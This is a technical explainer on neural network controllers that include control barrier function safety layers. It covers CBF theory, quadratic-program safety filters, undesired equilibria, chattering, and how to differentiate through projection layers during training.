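# Neural network controllers with built-in control barrier function safety layers

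## Control barrier functions and the safety filter built from them

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function that engineers use to keep a machine out of states it must never enter, such as a car running too close to the car ahead. They use it to build a safety filter, a small computation between the controller and the machine. The filter checks every command, passes the safe ones and changes the unsafe ones as little as possible. Such filters matter most when the controller is a neural network, because a network that performs well on average can still output a dangerous command in a situation its training did not cover. Engineers usually train the network first and attach the filter afterwards. In a neural network controller with a built-in safety layer, the same correction is the last stage of the network, and training optimises what the machine does after the correction.

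The technique comes from control theory and is now fairly widespread. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) lists applications to cars, teams of robots, quadrotors and walking machines.

### The system and the safe set

The standard setting is a system whose state x changes over time as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

The state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car in front. The dot means rate of change. The control input u is whatever the controller can set, such as throttle and brake. The function f(x) gives the motion of the system when the input is zero, and g(x) gives the effect of each input on each part of the state. Both can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x, but u appears only once, multiplied by g(x). Control theorists call such systems control-affine. Actuators have limits, so u must lie in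 some set U, such as all values between −1 and 1.

A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps the state to an input. Here the rule is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and its output û = π_θ(x) is the proposed input. Designers train the network by simulating trajectories of the controlled system, called rollouts, and adjusting θ to lower a cost, such as deviation from a desired speed plus control effort. They can add a penalty for unsafe states to that cost. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such penalties make the training problem easier but cannot guarantee that the safety constraint holds.

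The designer defines safety by choosing a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. The safe set is therefore every x with h(x) ≥ 0, and h(x) works as a safety margin. The property to prove is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it. A positive value of h at one moment does not prove this, since a car with a metre of margin left may be approaching an obstacle at 50 km/h.

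### The barrier condition

In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that if a system has no inputs and the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the boundary of the safe set, the set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

The theorem is exact but awkward as a design rule, because it doesn't restrict the controller until the system reaches the boundary of the safe set. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, note that methods that rely on the boundary alone produce inputs that jump, which may make the actuator chatter. Earlier barrier methods instead required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the margin could never shrink, and a car with 200 metres of spare road could not use any of it.

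The modern CBF condition lies between the two:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

Here α is a class-K function, meaning it is continuous and strictly increasing with α(0) = 0. CBFs use a version that also accepts negative arguments, which many papers call "extended" class-K. The margin h may fall no faster than α(h), and this limit shrinks to zero as the margin does. Far from the boundary, the condition barely restricts the controller. A steeper α permits a faster approach to the boundary.

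To turn this into a condition on the input, expand ḣ with the chain rule. The rate of change of h is its gradient times ẋ, and substituting the system equation for ẋ splits it into a part without u and a part with u. Control theorists write these as L_f h and L_g h·u, where L_f h = ∇h·f and L_g h = ∇h·g are the Lie derivatives of h. The condition becomes

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

L_f h is the rate at which the margin h would change with zero input. L_g h has one entry per input, which gives the sensitivity of the margin's rate of change to that input, so L_g h·u is the controller's contribution to the rate. The term α(h) is the fastest rate at which the margin is allowed to decrease. An input is unacceptable if it and the drift together reduce the margin faster than this.

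The function h is a control barrier function if, for some class-K function α, every state has at least one admissible input that satisfies this inequality. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) observe in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that any h with L_g h ≠ 0 everywhere qualifies if inputs are unlimited. Finding an h that qualifies can be hard when actuators have limits.

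The central theorem, as stated in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues, applies to any CBF h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set. Any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition at every state makes the safe set forward invariant. (Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in the state changes the input by at most a fixed multiple of that change.) To prove this, note that h = 0 on the boundary, so α(h) = 0 and the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0. Forward invariance then follows from Nagumo's theorem.

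A linear α shows more directly what happens inside the set. Take α(h) = γh with γ > 0, so that ḣ ≥ −γh. A quantity that shrinks at exactly the rate γh decays as an exponential, and the margin can never drop below that curve:

h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))·e^(−γt).

The right-hand side gets ever smaller but never reaches zero.

The condition also drives the system back when noise or modelling errors push it out of the safe set. Outside the set, h and therefore α(h) are negative, so the condition forces ḣ to be positive. Xu and colleagues showed that under a small, persistent disturbance, the system converges to a slightly enlarged version of the safe set, and the enlargement grows with the size of the disturbance.

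The inequality can exclude safe inputs for a given α, which the designer usually fixes in advance. If the safe set is closed and bounded, its boundary is regular, and some controller keeps the system inside it, then h is guaranteed to satisfy the CBF condition for some α, but not necessarily for the one the designer chose.

### From the condition to the filter

At any moment the state is known, so L_f h, L_g h and α(h) are plain numbers. The only unknown is u, which enters linearly, so the inputs that satisfy the condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a plane. Actuator limits usually form a polytope, a flat-sided convex body such as a box. The safe inputs are the part of that polytope inside the half-space. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this geometry.

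With two inputs, the set of allowed inputs can be drawn on paper. The actuator limits form a rectangle, and the boundary of the CBF condition is a straight line across it. The direction of L_g h sets the line's tilt, while L_f h + α(h) shifts the line as the state changes. A second obstacle with its own barrier adds a second line. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) point out in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* that safety, stability and actuator limits all give inequalities that are linear in the input, so any number of them leaves a convex polytope unless no input satisfies them all.

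The filter picks from this polytope the input closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − û‖² over u in U, subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The problem is called a CBF-QP because it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which make it a quadratic program. Its solution is the applied input, which the machine receives. If the proposed input is already safe, the solution is that input. Otherwise, the solution is the projection of the proposed input onto the polytope of safe inputs, a point on the polytope's surface.

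Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada first combined barrier functions with quadratic programs in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014). Their program had the barrier condition as a hard constraint and the approach to a desired cruising speed as a soft one, which the solver could relax for a penalty. It had no separate controller to correct, so it was not yet a filter in the present sense. Their barrier also grew to infinity at the edge of the safe set, where h falls to zero. The version above, from the 2019 survey, takes any existing controller and finds the smallest change that makes it safe. The computation is light enough for real hardware. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues mention related quadratic programs running 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

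With a single barrier and no actuator limits, the problem does not even need a solver. Compute the left-hand side of the condition at the proposed input,

η = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·û + α(h(x)).

If η ≥ 0, the proposed input is safe and u = û. If η < 0, the applied input is

u = û − η·L_g h(x)ᵀ / ‖L_g h(x)‖².

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2026) gives the formula with an additional weighting matrix, which is the identity here. The formula follows from the fact that the shortest path from a point to a plane is perpendicular to the plane, in this case along L_g hᵀ. Moving the input by s·L_g hᵀ raises the left-hand side of the constraint by s·‖L_g h‖². The shortfall is −η, so s = −η/‖L_g h‖² closes it exactly.

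The formula fails where L_g h = 0, because the input then has no immediate effect on the margin. For the same reason, a barrier needs a modified condition if the input appears only after differentiating h several times. With many constraints, there is generally no convenient closed form, so a numerical solver must compute the solution.

### A car following another car

A cruise-control problem from Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, is small enough to work by hand. They adapted the model from Zeng and colleagues. One car follows another that drives at a constant 16 m/s. The follower's speed v and the gap d between the cars change as

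v̇ = −0.1v + 2.5u, ḋ = 16 − v,

with u between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). The matrix printed in the paper leaves out the constant 16 and so makes the gap rate −v. The accompanying text has the lead car at 16 m/s, though, and the 2014 cruise-control paper writes the rate correctly as the lead car's speed minus the follower's.

The barrier is h = d − 1.8v. It encodes a driver's rule, adopted by Ames and colleagues in 2014, to keep a distance in metres of at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. With v in metres per second, that distance is 1.8v, or 1.8 seconds of travel. Because h contains the speed, its first derivative depends on the input u. A barrier on the gap alone would have the derivative 16 − v, which does not contain u.

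Differentiating h gives

ḣ = (16 − v) − 1.8(−0.1v + 2.5u) = 16 − 0.82v − 4.5u,

so L_f h = 16 − 0.82v and L_g h = −4.5. The sign is negative because accelerating increases the distance that the rule requires. With α(h) = h, a choice made here only for illustration, the CBF condition is

16 − 0.82v − 4.5u + h ≥ 0, or u ≤ (16 − 0.82v + h)/4.5.

If the follower is instead travelling at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 metres, the rule requires 54 metres, so h = 6 and the car is safe for the moment. The drift term is 16 − 24.6 = −8.6, so with no input the margin would shrink by 8.6 metres per second, which exceeds the allowance of 6. The condition becomes u ≤ −2.6/4.5, or about −0.58, and the safe inputs run from −1 to −0.58.

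Suppose the network outputs û = 0.5. Then η = −8.6 − 2.25 + 6 = −4.85, and the closed form gives u = 0.5 − 4.85/4.5 ≈ −0.58. The filter replaces moderate throttle with firm braking. With this input, the margin falls at exactly 6 metres per second, the fastest rate that α permits. When there is only one input, the projection caps û at the bound.

The choice of α matters a lot even in this small problem. With α(h) = 2h, the allowance doubles to 12, the bound moves to about 0.76, and the filter passes the 0.5 unchanged. With α(h) = h/2, the bound would be about −1.24, which requires more braking than the car can produce.

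If α(h) = h again and the network always outputs full throttle, as it might after training that rewarded only speed, the bound always lies below the proposed input. The filter is therefore always active, and the margin follows h = 6e^(−t) exactly. Solving the equations for speed and gap gives the following trajectory.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | h (m) | Proposed input | Applied input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
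| 0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 6.0 | 1 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 53.6 | 3.6 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 22.1 | 40.5 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 5 | 17.3 | 31.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Limit | 16.0 | 28.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |

The follower brakes hardest after about half a second, then eases off and settles behind the lead car at 16 m/s. The final gap is 28.8 metres, which is 1.8 times 16, and the final input of 0.64 just offsets drag at that speed. The car drives safely even though the network does not account for following distance, because the filter determines the input throughout.

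### Added filter and built-in layer

Write P for the correction, so that the applied input is P(π_θ(x)). There are two ways to obtain the weights θ.

A designer using an added filter trains the network alone, choosing θ to minimise the cost of trajectories driven by π_θ(x), and places P after it at deployment. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice. The approach is attractive because the filter works with any controller, including one trained by someone else, and training needs no quadratic programs.

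With a built-in layer, P is part of the controller from the start of training. The designer chooses θ to minimise the cost of trajectories driven by P(π_θ(x)), then deploys the same composite controller. Li and colleagues train their controller this way, using the CBF-QP to correct the network's output at every time step of every training rollout. Yang and colleagues compare an added filter with two built-in layers, one that uses the CBF-QP and one that uses a different map to the safe inputs.

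When both designs use the CBF-QP, the deployed controllers have the same form, a network followed by a projection, and the same theorem applies to both. Their weights differ because training measured the cost of different actions. At 30 m/s and a gap of 60 metres, a network trained alone learns from the consequences of applying its own output, 0.5. With the layer built in, the simulated car brakes at −0.58, and the training cost includes that braking and its consequences.

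## What goes wrong when the filter is added after training

A filter added after training replaces some of the network's outputs with safe ones, but the design doesn't ensure that the replacements are good in any other respect. They can delay the system or stop it permanently before it reaches its goal. They can also make the controls oscillate, or take the system into situations that weren't covered in the network's training.

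### A correction that ignores later cost

The CBF-QP minimises ‖u − û‖², which includes neither the training cost nor any later state. The filter would therefore reject a safe input slightly farther from û even if it would lead to a much better trajectory.

Yang and colleagues call such controllers myopic and contrast them with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a sequence of inputs by minimising a predicted cost over a future time window. For a nonlinear system, MPC must solve a nonconvex problem at every step. The CBF-QP needs much less computation because it optimises only for the present moment. On the car-following problem, Yang and colleagues measured a higher trajectory cost with an added filter than with no filter.

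A robot moving in a plane shows how the loss builds up. Its position x = (x₁, x₂), in metres, obeys ẋ = u, so the input is its velocity, and there are no actuator limits. The controller proposes û = −x, which heads straight for the goal at the origin and slows down on the way. A round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at c = (2, 0), and the barrier is h = ‖x − c‖² − 1.

The gradient of h is 2(x − c) and points directly away from the obstacle's centre. The filter adds a multiple of this gradient to the proposed input, so it can push the robot back but never sideways. Suppose the robot touches the obstacle on the side away from the goal, 1 cm off the horizontal axis. The controller proposes a speed of 3 m/s, nearly all of it into the obstacle. The filter removes the component into the obstacle and leaves 2 cm/s along the edge.

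The robot's speed along the edge is 2 sin φ, where φ is its angle around the obstacle, measured at the centre from the side away from the goal. It therefore takes about 2.9 seconds to slide round to φ = 120°, where the straight line to the goal clears the obstacle. At 3 m/s it would cover the same arc in 0.7 seconds. The filter makes the smallest correction possible at each instant.

### A robot that stops short of its goal

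At (3, 0), exactly on the axis, the robot does not move at all. The proposed input there is (−3, 0), the gradient of h is (2, 0), and h = 0. The left-hand side of the CBF condition is η = −6, so the applied input is

u = (−3, 0) + 6·(2, 0)/4 = (0, 0).

The robot is safe but never reaches the goal, because it has stopped at a resting point that the filter created. Control theorists call this point an undesired equilibrium. Without the filter, the system's only resting point was the goal.

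*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses the undesired points, away from the goal, where a filtered system can come to rest. For control-affine systems with one barrier, unlimited inputs and a controller that would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter, it proves that all these points lie on the boundary of the safe set. While the filter is active, it holds ḣ at exactly −α(h). At a resting point ḣ = 0, so α(h) = 0 and therefore h = 0. While the filter is inactive, the system follows the original controller, which rests only at the goal.

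Their result also gives the location of the resting points. For the robot, a boundary point is a resting point when the proposed velocity there points straight into the obstacle. This condition does not depend on the function α, so a designer cannot remove the resting point at (3, 0) by retuning it.

Whether the point matters in practice depends on its stability. An asymptotically stable resting point draws in every trajectory that starts near it. The point at (3, 0) is a saddle instead, which attracts along one direction and repels along another. At a distance ρ from the obstacle's centre, the robot's angle changes at the rate

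φ̇ = (2/ρ)·sin φ,

whether or not the filter is active, because the correction has no sideways part. Any angle other than zero therefore grows until the robot has gone round. Only a robot that starts exactly on the axis behind the obstacle gets stuck, and those starting points form a line, which has zero area. In a real machine, a little noise would free the robot after a delay like the one computed above.

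### When the resting point becomes a trap

A small change to the controller makes the same point stable. If the robot corrects its vertical error k times as strongly, so that û = (−x₁, −k·x₂), the angle near φ = 0 on the obstacle's edge changes at the rate (3 − k)φ. When k is greater than 3, the angle shrinks, and the robot returns to (3, 0) after every small push.

With k = 5, there are two more resting points on the edge, at φ = ±60°, and both are saddles. A robot that starts anywhere in the 120° wedge between them, behind the obstacle, ends up at (3, 0), whatever α is. The wedge includes the starting point (6, 4), which is more than four metres from the obstacle. Without the filter, the controller with k = 5 is the faster of the two because it brings the vertical error to zero sooner, so a designer who compared their unfiltered speeds would choose the one that gets stuck once the filter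 is added.

The geometric explanation uses a Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the goal and decreases along every trajectory of a working controller. One such function here is V = (x₁² + k·x₂²)/2. The filtered robot slides along the obstacle's edge towards lower V and stops permanently if it reaches a local minimum of V along that edge. The point (3, 0) is a local minimum when the curve of constant V through it bends more sharply than the edge, which again gives k > 3.

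Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found the same comparison of curvatures in a related program. Their program finds the smallest input that satisfies the barrier condition, with progress towards the goal as a soft constraint, and has no separate controller to correct. Their obstacle has radius 1.5 and is centred at (0, 3), which is the arrangement above scaled by 1.5 and rotated 90 degrees. Their Lyapunov function weights the two directions 6 to 1. A simulated robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, never reached the origin.

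Engineers usually judge a linear controller by the eigenvalues of the closed-loop system, which determine how fast the unfiltered system settles. These eigenvalues don't determine whether the filtered system can get stuck at an undesired resting point. Mestres and colleagues consider linear systems in the plane with two independent inputs and a round obstacle. For any pair of negative eigenvalues, they construct one controller that creates a stable undesired resting point and another whose only undesired resting point is a saddle.

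Obstacles with dents can be worse than round ones. The robot can come to rest in a dent on the side away from the goal, and Mestres and colleagues give an example in which this happens for all positive gains on the two axes. In another example, a single-input system with a U-shaped obstacle has a stable resting point inside the U for every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. They leave open whether a nonlinear controller, such as a neural network, could avoid creating this resting point.

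A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its goal. Mestres and colleagues construct a system in three dimensions that circles forever on the surface of a ball-shaped obstacle, for any choice of α. In the plane, a linear α with a steep enough slope rules out such cycles.

### One resting point that no controller can remove

No continuous controller can bring a robot safely to its goal from every starting point when a bounded obstacle is in the way. Daniel Koditschek proved this in 1987 with a topological argument. Robots that start behind the obstacle must pass it on one side or the other. A continuous controller gives neighbouring states nearly equal inputs, so between the starting points that lead to one side and those that lead to the other, there is at least one from which the robot passes on neither side.

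Mestres and colleagues show that for a single connected obstacle in the plane, leaving aside degenerate cases, the number of undesired resting points is odd and saddles outnumber stable points by one. The robot with k = 1 has one saddle, and with k = 5 it has two saddles and one stable point. The best possible outcome is therefore one saddle, and this limit also applies to a controller with a built-in layer, as long as its output is a continuous function of the state.

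This obstruction does not arise when the safe set has no holes, as with the inside of a disk. The number of undesired resting points is then even and can be zero. If there are any, half of them are saddles.

Several authors have tried to remove the traps by changing the quadratic program that Reis and colleagues studied. Reis and colleagues themselves added a variable that rotates the Lyapunov function as the system approaches the obstacle, and proved that the new program creates no resting points on the boundary. Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, object that this work assumes, without proof, that the new program always has a solution. Their own modification doesn't need that assumption, but it removes only the resting points inside the safe set and one type on its boundary. Reis and Aguiar (2024), in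 *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework*, aim only to make the undesired resting points unstable, which they do by reshaping the Lyapunov function. They work out the conditions for quadratic functions and two classes of system.

### Training the controller with the filter in place

Chen and colleagues leave the form of the program alone and train the controller on what happens after the correction. They optimise three things jointly:

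- the feedback gain K of a linear controller û = −Kx
- the slope of a linear α
- the weighting matrix G, which replaces the plain distance in the CBF-QP with a weighted one and so changes the direction of the correction

The barrier h stays fixed. The loss for a rollout is the squared distance from the goal at the end plus 0.1 times the integral of the squared distance over the rollout. Both terms are large when the robot gets stuck far from the goal, so training favours controllers that do not get stuck. Each training step simulates rollouts from 512 starting points in time steps of 0.02 seconds, with the filter active throughout, and differentiates the average loss with respect to the parameters.

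For several obstacles, Chen and colleagues merge the barriers h₁, …, h_M into one smooth function,

h̃ = −(1/β)·ln(Σ exp(−β·h_j)).

This function never exceeds the smallest h_j and lies at most ln(M)/β below it. The merged safe set is therefore slightly smaller than the true one, but the filter has a single constraint and keeps its closed form, so training doesn't need a quadratic program solver.

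Training could also ruin the controller underneath the filter. If a gradient step produced a gain K that made the unfiltered system unstable, the simulated costs could become enormous and the optimisation might never recover. Chen and colleagues prevent this by requiring a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx for the unfiltered linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu:

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) ≺ 0, with P ≻ 0.

The symbols mean that the first matrix is negative definite and P is positive definite, so the function is positive away from the goal and falls along every trajectory. Because the inequality multiplies the unknowns K and P together, they substitute Q = P⁻¹ and Y = KQ, which makes it linear:

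AQ + QAᵀ − BY − YᵀBᵀ ≺ 0.

They then replace each matrix inequality with a list of determinants that must be positive. The determinants are smooth functions of the parameters, so they work well with gradient methods.

The update rule, robust safe gradient flow, takes gradient steps in which each constraint can lose at most a fixed fraction of its remaining slack. This is much like the CBF condition, applied to the controller's parameters instead of the robot's position. If training starts from a stabilising gain and the steps are small enough, every later gain is also stabilising, even when the sampled gradients are inaccurate. The filter is inactive near the goal, so the goal remains stable with the filter in place. The proof does not show that training removes traps, which depends on how well training lowers the cost.

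Chen and colleagues tested the method on the planar robot ẋ = u, with an initial slope of 5 for α. They report undesired resting points.

| Safe set | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of a disk | 2, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside of one round obstacle | 1 stable | No stable one; the trajectories suggest one unstable point |
| Box with five elliptical obstacles | 3 stable, 1 unstable | Some remain, all unstable |

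In all three cases, every simulated trajectory of the trained controller stayed safe and reached the goal. With one round obstacle, the best result topology allows is a single unstable equilibrium. The count before training is probably incomplete in that case, because a stable equilibrium there must come with two saddles, by the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, and saddles are easy to miss in a plot of trajectories.

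Chen and colleagues do not test which of the three trained quantities removed the traps. The slope of α cannot have done so, because α affects neither the location nor the stability of a resting point. That leaves the gain and the weighting matrix. The experiments are also small, with linear gains, a robot that moves exactly as commanded, and no neural network. They show that training through the filter can remove traps, but not how reliably it does so for a network with thousands of weights.

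### Chattering

A network trained without the filter isn't trained to avoid triggering it, so it may keep proposing unsafe inputs indefinitely. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) attributes chattering to a controller repeatedly proposing inputs that would violate a constraint and the filter repeatedly correcting them, which makes the motion oscillate and wastes effort. The paper measures chattering by how much the applied input changes from one time step to the next.

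The filter can override the network constantly without causing oscillation. In the car-following example, the network always outputs full throttle and the filter overrides it at every moment, but in continuous time the applied input settles smoothly.

A digital filter computes an input and holds it until the next time step. Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and α(h) = γh. Whenever the filter is active, each step of length Δt multiplies the distance by 1 − γΔt. With γ = 5 and a step of 0.02 seconds, the factor is 0.9, and the robot approaches smoothly. With γ = 75 and the same step, the factor is −0.5, so from 1 cm away the robot overshoots the wall by 5 mm, backs out to 2.5 mm and drives in again. A steep α and a slow computer can together cause chattering and brief violations.

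Training with the filter in place can reduce chattering, since the controller can then learn not to push against the constraint.

### States the network never saw

A filtered system visits different states from an unfiltered one. With the same car and network as before, drag slows the unfiltered car towards 25 m/s but never below it, and the car hits the one in front after about 4.6 seconds. The filtered car settles at the lead car's speed of 16 m/s and spends nearly all its time close to that state, which no unfiltered rollout from the same start reaches.

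In such a state, the network extrapolates from its training data. The filter corrects unsafe outputs, but it passes safe outputs unchanged even when they are poor.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a controller to fly a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor drone, along a reference path. They trained it without a filter or any penalty for violating constraints, then added a filter for a flight on the real drone. The drone followed the path poorly, which they attribute to unforeseen interactions between the controller and the filter. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. Their filter predicts several steps ahead instead of using a CBF, so looking further ahead does not by itself solve the problem. The experiment did not separate the effect of unfamiliar states on tracking from the effect of the filter's corrections.

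### When an added filter does little harm

An added filter does not reduce performance if it never changes the control input. Mestres and colleagues prove that this happens when the safe set is a region V ≤ c, where V is a Lyapunov function of the original controller. The controller already moves the system towards lower V, so the system never leaves this region. The same is true of the robot with û = −x if it only has to stay within 5 metres of the goal. With h = 25 − ‖x‖², the margin h grows at the rate 2‖x‖², so the filter passes every input unchanged.

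The harm is also limited when the only undesired resting point is a saddle, as with the round obstacle and k = 1, because almost every trajectory still reaches the goal, though some arrive late. Mestres and colleagues show that for linear systems in the plane with a single input, a valid barrier and a round obstacle, every stabilising linear controller leaves exactly one undesired resting point, a saddle. Such a system has no undesired resting points if the safe set is instead a bounded region with a smooth boundary that every ray from the goal crosses once.

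Adding a filter after training works best when the neural network's proposals are nearly always safe already. Designers can encourage this by penalising unsafe states during training. Yang and colleagues did so in the car-following experiment, but the network still violated the safety constraint when they ran it without the filter.

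## Training through a projection layer

When the built-in layer is the CBF-QP, the applied input is

u = P(x, û), with û = π_θ(x).

The correction P depends on the state x as well as on the proposed input, because the state determines the constraints of the quadratic program. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the expected cost of a rollout:

J(θ) = E[ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(x(t), u(t)) dt + ω·G(x(T)) ].

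The running cost ℓ applies throughout the rollout and can penalize, for example, control effort. The terminal cost G, weighted by ω, penalizes the final state. The horizon T is the length of the rollout. The expectation is over initial states, which the designer draws from a chosen distribution so that the controller works from many starting points. Li and colleagues use this form, while Yang and colleagues use only a running cost for the car-following problem. A designer who worries about rare bad rollouts can replace the average with a worst-case or risk-sensitive measure. This leaves the quadratic program unchanged, as *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026) points out.

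The minimisation has no safety constraint on θ because the layer corrects the output whatever the weights are. A network with random weights is as safe as a trained one, and training affects only the objective. Designers can therefore use ordinary gradient methods such as Adam.

### One training step

Li and colleagues set out the procedure line by line. With time steps of length Δt, one update of the weights goes as follows:

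1. Sample a batch of initial states.
2. Evaluate the network at each current state to get the proposed input û.
3. Solve the CBF-QP to get the applied input u.
4. Add Δt·ℓ(x, u) to the cost and advance the simulation to x + Δt·(f(x) + g(x)u).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the horizon, then add the terminal cost and average over the batch.
6. Differentiate the average cost with respect to θ and move θ a small distance against the gradient.

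Training through a projection layer requires solving many quadratic programs. In *Opt-ODENet*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a controller to steer a unicycle, a simple wheeled robot, past an obstacle. Each update uses a batch of 32 one-second rollouts with steps of 0.01 seconds, so it requires solving 3,200 quadratic programs.

The differentiation in the last step runs backwards through the rollout. Let p_k be the derivative of the cost from step k onwards with respect to the state x_k. The derivative of the cost with respect to the applied input at step k is then

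q_k = Δt·∂ℓ/∂u + Δt·g(x_k)ᵀp_{k+1}.

The first term is the immediate cost of the input, and the second is its effect on everything that follows. To find the effect of the weights, the chain rule continues from the applied input to the proposed input and from there into the network, so step k contributes

(∂π/∂θ)ᵀ(∂P/∂û)ᵀq_k

to the gradient. The state needs a similar update before the calculation can move back one more step:

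p_k = Δt·∂ℓ/∂x + (∂x_{k+1}/∂x_k)ᵀp_{k+1} + (∂P/∂x + ∂P/∂û·∂π/∂x)ᵀq_k,

where ∂x_{k+1}/∂x_k is the derivative of the simulation step with the input held fixed.

Automatic differentiation software carries out this recursion if it has the layer's two derivatives, ∂P/∂û and ∂P/∂x. Miao and colleagues use the continuous-time version, the adjoint method, which finds p by solving a second differential equation backwards in time and saves memory.

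### The derivative of the projection

When the proposed input is safe, the layer returns it unchanged, so ∂P/∂û is the identity matrix I and the layer does not change the gradient.

When a single CBF condition is active and no actuator limit is, the closed form from the filter applies. Write a for the column vector L_g hᵀ, the normal of the constraint. Then

u = û − η·a/‖a‖², with η = L_f h + aᵀû + α(h).

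A small change dû in the proposed input changes η by aᵀdû, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The derivative is therefore

∂P/∂û = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

This matrix deletes the part of a change that points along a and keeps the part at right angles to it. The robot that touches the round obstacle at (3, 0) has a = (2, 0), which gives

∂P/∂û = [0 0; 0 1].

If the network proposes to drive into the obstacle slightly faster or slower, the robot's motion does not change. The filter leaves changes in sideways velocity intact, so training can still teach the network to propose faster motion along the obstacle's edge, which the filter never adds on its own.

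*ENFORCE* (2025) notes that, for projections of this kind, the matrix never lengthens a vector, so the gradient cannot grow as it passes back from the applied input to the proposed one. The derivative with respect to the state has no such bound because it includes division by ‖a‖². It can become very large where the input has little effect on the margin.

### Several constraints at once

With several constraints there is usually no closed form to differentiate, but the conditions that identify the solution will do instead. Write the CBF-QP as

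minimise ½‖u − û‖² subject to Au ≤ b.

For a CBF condition, the row of A is −L_g h and the entry of b is L_f h + α(h). Each actuator limit adds another row. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions state that u is the solution exactly when there are numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, one per constraint, such that Au ≤ b and

u − û + Aᵀλ = 0,

λᵢ(Aᵢu − bᵢ) = 0 for every i.

The multiplier λᵢ measures how strongly constraint i pushes the solution away from the proposed input. By the second equation, λᵢ is zero when constraint i holds with strict inequality.

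Now let the data change slightly and differentiate both equations:

du − dû + Aᵀdλ + dAᵀλ = 0,

dλᵢ(Aᵢu − bᵢ) + λᵢ(Aᵢdu + dAᵢu − dbᵢ) = 0.

An inactive constraint has λᵢ = 0 and Aᵢu < bᵢ, so the second equation forces dλᵢ = 0 and the constraint drops out. For an active constraint with λᵢ > 0, the first term vanishes, which leaves Aᵢdu + dAᵢu = dbᵢ. This equation means that the solution has to stay on the constraint surface as that surface moves. The resulting equations are linear in du and dλ, so a computer can solve for them directly.

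If A does not change and the active rows, collected in a matrix Ā, are linearly independent, the result is

du = (I − Āᵀ(ĀĀᵀ)⁻¹Ā)dû + Āᵀ(ĀĀᵀ)⁻¹db̄.

The first term is the effect of the network and reduces to I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² when Ā has one row. The second term is the effect of the state, which shifts the constraints through b̄, the entries of b for the active rows. If A also depends on the state, dA adds further terms.

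Each independent active constraint removes one direction from the first term. When there are as many of these constraints as inputs, the solution is at a corner of the set of safe inputs and the first term is zero. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which every coordinate may be at most 1 and the network outputs 2 in each. The projected point has every coordinate equal to 1, and small changes to the network's output do not move it. The paper replaces the exact derivative with I − ddᵀ, where d is the unit vector from the projected point to the original one. This substitute removes only the direction d, so a gradient can pass through at a corner. It does not help a controller with a single input, because d is then the only direction.

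### OptNet and cvxpylayers

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) made quadratic programs usable as layers in this way. Earlier work had often unrolled the numerical solver, treating each iteration as a further network layer and differentiating through all of them. Amos and Kolter instead differentiated the KKT conditions at the solution, so the work of computing the gradient does not depend on the number of iterations. Their interior-point solver, qpth, already factorises almost the same matrix to find the solution, so the backward pass can reuse the factors and adds very little computation.

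OptNet was not designed for control. In its main demonstration, a network learned to solve 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles from 9,000 solved examples, without being given the rules. Training turned an arbitrary constraint matrix into one that encoded them. In a CBF layer, the designer supplies the constraints, and training uses the same derivatives to adjust the network in front of the layer.

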